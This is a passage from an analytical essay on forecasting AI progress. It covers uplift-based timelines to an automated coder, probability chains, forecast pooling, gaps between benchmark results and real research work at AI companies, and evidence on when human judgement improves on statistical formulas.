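where u₀ is today's uplift and d the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. The table shows how the answer changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

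| Input changed | Months until automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Target is 32 | 25 |

The alternative values for uplift are plausible. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in April 2026, and the target in the full AI Futures Model is 32. METR's note suggests that uplift could narrow the forecast. A range of 13 to 44 months is narrower than one of 21 years, but it is still wide, mostly because it is unclear how much AI helps programmers today.

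The doubling time is based on two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. The gain over no uplift therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because the model behind the second survey, Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt that progress was slower. The two survey figures are also only roughly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

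The other new anchor is revenue. The Project fits an exponential curve relating the leading developer's annualised revenue to the ECI, and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Because revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, the Project used judgement to lower the assumed growth rate. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, but the Project used a median of five- to sevenfold.

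Each of the three authors chose his own weights, and uplift received the most weight. They preferred it to the time horizon because they had a clearer idea of what value of uplift an automated coder would need, and because uplift's growth looks closer to exponential. The advantage they saw in the time horizon is that outsiders can measure it better. These reasons are sensible, but they are judgements about the methods and don't come from comparing past errors.

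The weights mattered little because all the anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. Sarma and colleagues also recommend triangulating between several imperfect signals. But agreement between methods is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. The same people chose the parameters for every anchor, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before settling his inputs for the full one. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median was already mid-2028 in April, so his uplift estimates in August brought him back to almost the same date.

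The forecasters applied judgement again after the mixture. Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier because of how closely events had followed AI 2027. Lifland moved his later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

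All these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters explicitly adopted this condition in August, after finding that some of them had been assuming it while their published material implied the opposite. The condition makes the forecast clearer, but it leaves out the effects of government action and of companies deciding to wait. Anyone who wants to predict what will actually happen has to account for these effects.

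### Multiplying the steps to adoption

One way to include people's decisions is to divide adoption into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a hospital will be using an AI system to plan cancer treatment by the end of 2030. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance that a system will pass the relevant tests by 2028. If it does, there is a 0.6 chance that it will work well on real patients. If it works, there is a 0.5 chance that the hospital will choose to use it, and if the hospital wants it, a 0.8 chance that the government will permit it. The chance that all of this happens is

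0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

The chain shows where better information would be most useful. If new benchmark results make the first step certain, the answer rises only to 0.24. If the hospital's managers turn out to be enthusiastic and the third probability rises to 0.8, the answer becomes 0.35. A forecaster with a week to improve the estimate would therefore do better to interview managers than to refit the benchmark curve.

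An official can also use a chain to estimate how much her own decision would change the probability of an outcome. Sarma and colleagues observe that policymakers have often ignored forecasts because a single probability, such as 20%, does not show whether a particular action would change it. In the example, a promise to permit the system would raise the chance of use from 0.22 to 0.27, while a ban would reduce it to zero, so the government can prevent this use by itself but can do much less to bring it about.

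Each probability in the chain should be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. People often estimate each step separately and then multiply, which gives the wrong answer when the steps affect each other. Suppose the hospital would want the system with probability 0.6 if the government permitted it and 0.1 if the government did not. With a 0.8 chance of permission, the hospital's overall chance of wanting the system is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5, the figure in the original chain. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.40, but the chance that the government permits the system and the hospital wants it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Using 0.48 brings the whole chain to 0.26.

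Success at one step can also make the next less likely. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber because it was so capable, and a government might likewise be more nervous about a system that works well. If the probability of permission for such a system is only 0.6, the probability of the whole chain falls to 0.16.

A long enough chain also makes almost any event look unlikely. Suppose the forecaster replaces "the hospital chooses to use it" with five smaller steps: the board agrees, the finance office pays, the technicians install it, the staff complete their training and the doctors start using it. For these to multiply to the original 0.5, each needs a conditional probability of about 0.87. If she gives each a cautious-sounding 0.75, the hospital's part of the chain drops to 0.24 and the final answer from 0.22 to 0.10, even though she has learned nothing new about the hospital.

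Small errors also accumulate. If she underestimates each of the original four steps by a tenth, her answer is a third too low. A chain also describes only one route to the outcome. Doctors might use a chatbot on their own phones without any decision by the hospital. If there is a 10% chance of that when the official route fails, the total probability rises from 0.22 to 0.29.

A forecaster who multiplies probabilities along a chain of steps can limit the chain to the few steps for which she has separate evidence, list other routes to the outcome, and write down an overall probability before multiplying. If this estimate and the product differ greatly, she should look for the step responsible instead of assuming that the product is right.

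### Pooling finished forecasts

Sometimes the forecaster has two complete forecasts and no breakdown of either. Suppose a trend model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and a panel gives it 0.2. The simplest pool is their average, 0.55. She could instead average the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 9 and 0.25, so

√(9 × 0.25) = 1.5,

and odds of 1.5 correspond to a probability of 0.60.

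The two rules differ most when one forecast is extreme. If the trend's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the simple average moves from 0.55 to about 0.60, but the log-odds average rises to 0.83. Log-odds pooling therefore suits sources whose track record justifies their confidence. Analysts who were nearly certain of a quick Russian victory in 2022 would have dominated such a pool. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 determines the pooled result, whatever probabilities the other sources give.

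Before choosing a rule for combining two probabilities, the forecaster should check that both refer to the same event. If 0.9 is the chance that a system will pass its tests and 0.2 is the chance that a hospital will use it, the two sources may not disagree. The chain of probabilities in the hospital example began with a 0.9 chance of capability and ended with a 0.22 chance of use. Averaging 0.9 and 0.2 would give 0.55, two and a half times the chance of adoption that the chain implies.

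For forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's ECI, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights in 1969. Suppose the trend has a typical error of s₁ and the judge a typical error of s₂, their errors have a correlation of r, and neither is consistently too high or too low. If the trend gets weight w and the judge 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)rs₁s₂.

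The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (s₂² − rs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂).

Suppose the judge's errors are twice as large as the trend's, so s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the trend | Weight on the judge | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | −0.08 | 0.99 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, adding even this much noisier judge reduces the typical error by 11%, but at a correlation of 0.3 the reduction is only 2%. At 0.6, the judge's best weight is negative. In that case, if the trend forecast were 10 and the judge's were 14, the combined forecast would be about 9.7, because the judge's higher figure would suggest that the trend forecast was also too high.

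The judge should get a positive weight only if r is less than s₁/s₂, which is 0.5 here. If a panellist looks up METR's trend, adds some random error and reports the result, her errors have a correlation of exactly s₁/s₂ with those of the trend, so her best weight is zero. Even sincere and well-informed panellists may be close to this position if they have all studied the same chart. A less accurate judge with separate sources, such as someone who has spent a month in hospitals, can be more useful to the pool.

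In practice nobody knows r exactly. If a forecaster can compare both sources on only ten past questions, an estimated correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8. Even if she knows the sizes of the errors exactly, that interval implies a weight on the trend of anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3. A weight of 0.89 would be far more precise than the evidence supports. A simpler rule, such as a small fixed weight for the judge, is easier to defend, but only tests on past forecasts can show whether it beats the trend alone.

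The formula also assumes that neither source is consistently biased. A capability trend could predict adoption years too early every time, and correcting that bias before combining the sources works better than any choice of w.

### When a model and its own forecasters disagree

People can use judgement to set a model's inputs, or they can judge the outcome directly. A 2023 comparison shows how much the resulting forecasts can differ. Epoch AI had released the Direct Approach, an interactive model of when transformative AI would arrive. It uses scaling laws to estimate the computation required, then uses trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to project when developers will reach that level.

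The previous year, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various subjects. Some of its questions resembled inputs to Epoch AI's model. Rose Hadshar and the institute replaced those inputs with the tournament's forecasts and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
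| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, in factors of ten | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Model's median year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' direct answer for 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Spending growth explained more of the difference between the models' dates than any other input. Over a decade, spending rises 2.8-fold at 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, and 19-fold at 34%, the bottom of Epoch AI's. Some tournament teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that technology companies were starting to cut back.

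Yet even with these cautious inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, 14 times the median of 3.75% that superforecasters gave when asked directly. A defender of the model can say that people who accept the inputs should accept the result or name the part of the model they reject. People who reason from history tend to give a low number when asked directly about something unprecedented, and small probabilities are hard to judge. In the main tournament, held earlier, the superforecasters' median for the same event by 2100 was only 2.75%, although that date allows 30 more years. They may have changed their minds between rounds, but there is little reason to treat 3.75% as a precise estimate.

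The forecasters can reply that they never endorsed the model. They supplied a few of its inputs, and the estimate of how much computation is needed came from Epoch AI. Hadshar makes the same point and warns against reading the 53% as the forecasters' overall view. Epoch AI likewise presented the model's output as an illustration of what well-informed extrapolation predicts, not as its staff's overall view.

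The inputs may also misrepresent what the forecasters believed. The tournament's question about algorithms was about the efficiency of training on ImageNet, an old benchmark for image recognition. Some forecasters who gave low forecasts assumed that nobody would bother to improve efficiency on it. They could still have expected rapid progress elsewhere. If so, inputs that matched their beliefs would have been higher, and the gap between the model's forecast and their direct answer would have been even wider.

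Their best defence is that the direct question covered much more than whether a capable system would exist. It defined transformative AI as AI that leads to a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. Growth that fast requires companies to adopt AI on an enormous scale and governments to let them, and the Direct Approach has no inputs for either.

The two answers can therefore be consistent. If 15% growth can happen only after the model's conditions are met, the superforecasters' figures imply a probability of 3.75/53 ≈ 7% that it would then follow by 2070, and the experts' figures imply 16/65 ≈ 25%. Seven per cent is roughly the chance that four further steps would all succeed if each had even odds. Someone who expects adoption to be slow could defend that figure, but it would be extreme for someone who expects AI to do most work as soon as it can.

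Averaging the model's 53% with the superforecasters' 3.75% gives 28%, or 17% if the average is taken in log-odds, but neither figure corresponds to a view about how adoption would go. A forecaster with both numbers should first ask the superforecasters for the missing conditional probability. If they put it at about 7%, their 3.75% already takes the computing trend into account, and averaging it with the 53% would count that trend twice.

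## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Benchmark scores can be far higher than practical performance and still help a forecaster if the two rise together. Until 2026 there was little evidence on whether they do. OpenAI and Google have since published how often AI agents succeed at tasks from their own researchers. Other studies have measured whether AI makes programmers faster and whether more software gets finished as a result.

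### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026. For each task that researchers had delegated, an AI agent judged whether it had succeeded and how long a human would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths.

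In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a person had stepped in at least once. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that description by completing a few such tasks, so forecasters also need to know how often it completes them.

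In its November 2026 update, OpenAI estimates that the rate of success without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The company had also revised its method, so the September and November figures do not form a single series.

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from the update reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single kinds of task, so the rows may overlap.

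| Work given to agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Benchmarks are most developed in programming, yet OpenAI's agents did worst at one kind of programming. A forecaster who ranked these jobs by AI's coding scores would have got much of the order wrong.

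The differences also make the overall trend harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If half the delegated tasks are monitoring and half are code for running models, agents succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grows to three quarters of the tasks, the rate rises to 66% without any improvement in the agents.

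Such a shift probably does not explain the whole gain. If those two success rates stayed fixed, monitoring would have to grow from nothing to about two fifths of the work to raise the overall success rate from 25% to 46%. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as they improved, in which case the figures understate progress. OpenAI's September post contains signs of both changes. The use of agents for monitoring and technical help, the jobs they do best, had grown notably, but researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer work.

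Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the traffic. This evidence, which does not depend on an AI classifier, fits the 72% success rate on technical questions and suggests that agents are replacing some human work, at least in troubleshooting.

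Google published a similar chart for Gemini 4 Argon in October, covering only one period. Its safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that AI is automating some components of AI research but that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration".

### Where the factor of 33 comes from

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He then uses each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to work out the task length that METR's chart would imply for the same success rate. The results are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his estimates for real work.

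Naam set the 16 minutes higher than OpenAI's own figures would give because some failures aren't really the agent's fault, such as when a researcher makes an ambiguous request or a tool breaks. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

The nine hours is also an estimate, because METR had not measured such a horizon. Naam used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. Mythos Preview's measured horizon of 3.1 hours is only about 12 times 16 minutes, so the rest of the factor of 33 depends on the rule continuing to hold for newer models.

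Some of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, while a company's researchers work on code they know. Naam cites an estimate that METR's task lengths could be up to ten times as long as an insider would need, and METR's own test found they were 5 to 18 times as long. A task that takes an insider 16 minutes might count as more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. After a tenfold correction, the remaining gap is 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google.

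However, OpenAI's selection of tasks may hide part of the gap. Its September analysis excluded work whose outcome the company's classifier could not determine. That probably removed many of the tasks whose quality people would disagree about, and benchmarks cover those tasks worst.

### Constant and widening gaps

If the gap between benchmarks and real work is constant, a forecaster can still use the benchmark trend by moving every date later by a fixed amount, as with a constant error in METR's task lengths. If the gap is a factor of 33, real work is log₂33 ≈ 5 doublings behind, or about 20 months if horizons double every four months.

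If the gap is widening, no fixed delay will correct the forecast. With G₀ for the gap today, d₁ for the doubling time on benchmarks and d₂ for the doubling time in real work, the gap after a time t is

G(t) = G₀ × 2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂).

The table estimates when AI will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, starting from Naam's 16 minutes. All the estimates assume that benchmark horizons double every four months, which would bring them to 40 hours in about nine months.

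| Doubling time in real work | What happens to the gap | Wait for 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Stays at 33 | 2.4 years |
| 8 months | Doubles every 8 months | 4.8 years |
| 19 months | Doubles every 5 months | 11 years |

Whether the gap is growing therefore matters much more than its size today. Naam says it is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

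OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check, which is to draw the logistic curve that METR uses through the two success rates for March and again for October. This treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of those ranges.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
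| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The time horizon on real work has nearly kept pace with the benchmarks at 50% success but, as Naam argues, has fallen far behind at 80%. The October value equals his partly by coincidence, because he had adjusted the data upwards. The two horizons diverge because the fitted curve became flatter. Agents improved a great deal on long tasks, but the curve implies that they still fail many short ones.

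If that is right, it supports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection to METR's headline figures. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. A company that needs an agent to be right 80% of the time would have seen little progress since March.

But the 80% figures are very sensitive to small changes in the data. No agent came near 80% on tasks of two hours or more, so the calculation has to extrapolate to tasks about a tenth as long. If the October success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been 50% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, the doubling time would have been less than five months, and the gap would have been roughly constant instead of widening.

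A different curve also fits the data fairly well. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible for any agent, because the instructions are ambiguous or the agent lacks access to a file. The observed success rate is then

0.85 / (1 + t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon on the requests that are possible. With h at 1.05 hours in March and 3.34 hours in October, this gives 23% and 13% for March, exactly as OpenAI reported after rounding. For October it gives 46% and 32%, against a reported 46% and 35%. On this reading, horizons at every success rate doubled about every four months, and the gap did not widen at all.

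The impossible requests would also make the gap look larger. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. In this model, the impossible requests shorten the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only 30%. Naam's adjustment addresses this problem, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many requests are impossible.

Naam's comparison also covers only four months, and the horizon would have to double just once in that time for the gap to stay constant. His benchmark figures for those months are also extrapolated. The data are therefore strong evidence that AI is much less reliable at work than its benchmark horizons imply, but only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Google's data add to the evidence for a gap, but they cover a single period and so cannot show a trend.

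### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR has listed ways its original tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin quotes the list in his criticism of the chart. A program had to score every task, which limited open-ended work and value judgements. The agent did not have to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks required it to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalised mistakes heavily.

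Office work differs in most of these respects. Lee points out that tasks are often connected to other tasks, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that the goal can change halfway through. An agent that writes a correct program for the old goal would pass a test but produce nothing useful for its employer. People may also disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

METR's new task suite includes more open-ended work for this reason. In one exercise, models design new AI evaluations. A program could hardly score this work, because an evaluation can run without errors but measure nothing of interest, and only someone who knows the field will notice.

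In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested the same difference on research. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave agents those questions, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. Still, an automatic check that the code ran would have missed the reasons for the rejections.

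Google's account of a single night's work shows how much the result can depend on the person judging it. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unsupervised run in which the model tried to speed up a large program with nearly 17,000 automatic tests. Human reviewers accepted two of the model's optimisations and rejected four. The accepted changes cut the preparation time for long sessions by about 40% and made the program load 21% faster from a cold start. A score based on the share of usable proposals would be 33%, but the team gained a much faster program and had to do little more than review six proposals. The paper is also a launch advertisement, and Google would have been less likely to write about a night that produced nothing.

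A task can be hard even when it is scored automatically. METR's "expenditure horizon" compares what an AI agent and a human must spend to achieve the same improvement. METR first tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training time gives an unambiguous measure of success. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had cut that time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500.

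In a contest that started from an already highly optimised version, METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons, the amounts beyond which a human was better value, ranged from zero to $3,300. Unlike in most benchmarks, skilled people had already found the easy improvements, as they have in many real jobs. A benchmark that starts every model from a poor first version will therefore overstate what AI adds to mature work. METR ran the test before the newest models came out, so the dollar amounts may already be too low.

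### From faster coding to finished software

A success rate does not show how much time an agent saves, because someone has to check its work. Take a three-hour task that an agent completes 46% of the time, and a researcher who does the task herself whenever the agent fails. If checking takes 20 minutes, her average time is

20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes,

a saving of 35%. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average is 187 minutes and she would have been quicker without the agent. She gains only if she can check the result in less than 46% of the time the task would take her, or about 83 minutes. TechRadar's report on the OpenAI update says that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, so long checks are a real possibility.

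In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI makes experienced programmers faster. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Beforehand they had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The 19% slowdown is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Such trials become harder to run as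 AI gets more useful, because fewer people will agree to be randomly assigned to work without it.

The programmers' mistaken belief still matters because much of the recent evidence is opinion. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The median researcher also said they would have given up 40% of the team's staff for three months to keep the best coding agents. Answers this lopsided are unlikely to come entirely from error. But METR's participants were wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect, so such answers are not a sound basis for a productivity figure.

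Output is harder to misjudge. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match. If benchmarks measure the ability to write code, their gains had carried over strongly to coding activity, weakly to releases and hardly at all to use.

Delays elsewhere in the process could explain why releases rose less than code output. If coding originally took about 36% of the time, and design, testing and approval took the rest, making coding 2.8 times faster would speed up the whole process by 30%. Even an infinitely fast coding agent would then raise releases by only 56% until AI or new working practices sped up the other stages. The same numbers could also arise if programmers were producing a lot of code that nobody needed. Data on how long each release spent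 in each stage would separate these explanations.

### The replies from those who trust benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all of this and still expect the trend to hold, because performance on messy tasks may start lower but improve at the same rate as on tidy ones. Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating the longer tasks in their original data on 16 features that make work messy. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them as on the less messy ones. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, though, so the result covers only part of the range from benchmarks to office work.

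They can also point out that Naam's figures measure what agents do unaided, while most people use AI as an assistant. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that AI was speeding up research there mainly by assisting staff. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, according to METR's findings, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An agent whose unaided 80% horizon is 16 minutes could have a large effect on the work of a researcher who gives it fifty 16-minute tasks a day.

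In the Anthropic case, benchmark scores also measure real output. AI research produces better models, so if models improve faster because staff use AI, then AI has done useful work by the company's own standard. METR attributed most of the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's index scores to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

AI's role in the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's conclusion also concerns progress on "well-specified tasks". The index measures faster improvement on those tasks, which leaves open whether the resulting models are also improving faster at poorly specified ones.

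The other two companies report much less acceleration. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. That would be 17% faster if the two indices were comparable, but TechRadar notes that they are not. Google found no significant acceleration of the whole research process. Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI, or its measure may be more sensitive. If AI agents at all three companies are about equally good, differences in how researchers use them would matter more than benchmark scores.

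### Data that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from giving successive models the same real tasks. A company could save several hundred requests that its researchers made in October 2026, along with the files and tools the agents had at the time, and run every new model on them, so that the mix of tasks stays the same. People who know the work should judge the results without knowing which model produced them, and mark the requests that no one could have completed. They should also time some of the tasks themselves, since the current task lengths are an AI system's estimates.

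The sample needs many tasks that take between five minutes and an hour. The 80% horizon seems to fall in that range, so forecasters could measure it directly instead of inferring it from tasks of two hours or more. The same models should also be tested on METR's new suite, so that both sides of the comparison are measured. If developers trained on the saved tasks, those tasks would become another benchmark, so the company should keep them private. It should also draw a fresh sample each year and test some older models on both the old and new samples.

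A year of such data would probably be enough to tell which doubling time is right. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon on real work should reach about two hours by October 2027 if it doubles every four months, but only 25 minutes if it doubles every 19 months.

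## Does judgement improve on a formula?

A forecaster who has reason to doubt a trend line must decide whether to adjust its forecast. Psychologists and sales managers have faced the same choice for decades, and researchers have often been able to check whether the adjustments helped. Hardly any of these tests involved AI, but they cover far more forecasts than the AI field has produced.

### Clinicians and equations

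Meehl started this line of research with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone reads the file and forms an opinion, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In the statistical method, an equation based on earlier cases combines the facts, so anyone who enters the same facts gets the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on outcomes such as students' grades and whether prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the equation predicted about as well as the clinician or better.

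By the 1990s, 136 studies had compared predictions made by an equation with predictions made by people. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* concluded that the equation was almost always at least as accurate as the person. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the equation's average advantage at about 10%. The equation was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in about half neither side had a substantial lead. In a later preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that clinicians won in no more than 5% of studies, though some of the meta-analysis's calculations put the share as high as 16%.

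People predict less accurately than equations mainly because they combine information less consistently. They are good at noticing things, but they weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next, which adds error. A forecaster can therefore use human judgement as an input and use a rule to combine the inputs. To predict which hospitals will adopt an AI system, she could ask someone who knows each hospital to rate the staff's enthusiasm from 1 to 5, then enter the rating in an equation alongside the hospital's budget and past software purchases.

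These results support using a trend line only to forecast the quantity it describes. Meehl's equations predicted grades from earlier students' grades. METR's line is likewise fitted to past time horizons, so the clinical studies are some reason to trust it for the next time horizon but none to trust it for adoption. The equations were also applied to new people who resembled the old ones, whereas an AI trend always extends into a range where nobody has data.

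### Broken legs

Meehl also described when a person should overrule the equation. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster learns that he has just broken his leg. The equation doesn't account for broken legs, because too few people in the data had one. The fact is decisive and easy to check, so a sensible forecaster would ignore the equation.

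The trouble is that people see broken legs everywhere. Suppose an equation makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. In 50 cases there is a real broken leg and the equation is wrong. In the other 950 it is right 80% of the time, so it gets 760 right in total. An expert reviews the predictions and reverses any that she thinks are exceptions. She spots 40 of the 50 real ones, which is impressive, but she also sees an exception in one in ten of the ordinary cases. Of those 95 reversals, 76 spoil a correct prediction and 19 happen to fix a wrong one. The overall change is

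40 + 19 − 76 = −17,

so she makes the predictions worse despite catching four fifths of the real exceptions. If she raised only half as many false alarms, she would improve the total by about 11. She would gain more from being stricter about what counts as an exception than from looking harder for the ten she missed.

Strictness is difficult because people can explain almost anything. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, retell an example from Nassim Taleb. On the day in December 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture, US government bond prices rose, then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News used the capture to explain both movements. AI news can support opposing explanations just as easily. When a developer delays a model, one commentator concludes that progress has stalled and another that the model is too powerful to release, and each has a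 reason to move the trend line.

Adjusting a forecast also feels like a skill, and people tend to believe they have more control over things that take skill and effort. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that this belief encourages forecasters to adjust even more. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then approve the later ones unchanged once they feel they have done enough. This is only an anecdote, but if it is true, a forecast's place on the agenda affected whether anyone found a reason to change it.

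### Sixty thousand sales forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) tested judgemental adjustment using more than 60,000 demand forecasts. The forecasts came from four companies based in Britain, described in Fildes and Goodwin (2007): a national retailer, an international food company, a pharmaceutical subsidiary and a maker of own-label cleaning products. At each company, software produced a forecast from past sales, and staff then decided whether to change it. The food company changed 91% of its forecasts. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

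The staff often had information that the software did not use, because the software generally relied on what Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, call a simple univariate method, which looks only at a product's past sales. A supermarket's plan to halve the price next month would be a real broken leg, since past sales would not reflect it. Even so, adjustments at the three companies other than the retailer cut the average percentage error by only 3.6 percentage points.

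That average combines some very good adjustments with many bad ones. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference and sometimes reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that people risk a large adjustment only when they have solid information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. If they are right, a company can't get the same benefit by ordering its staff to make bigger adjustments, because people would inflate their adjustments to comply and size would no longer be a sign of good information.

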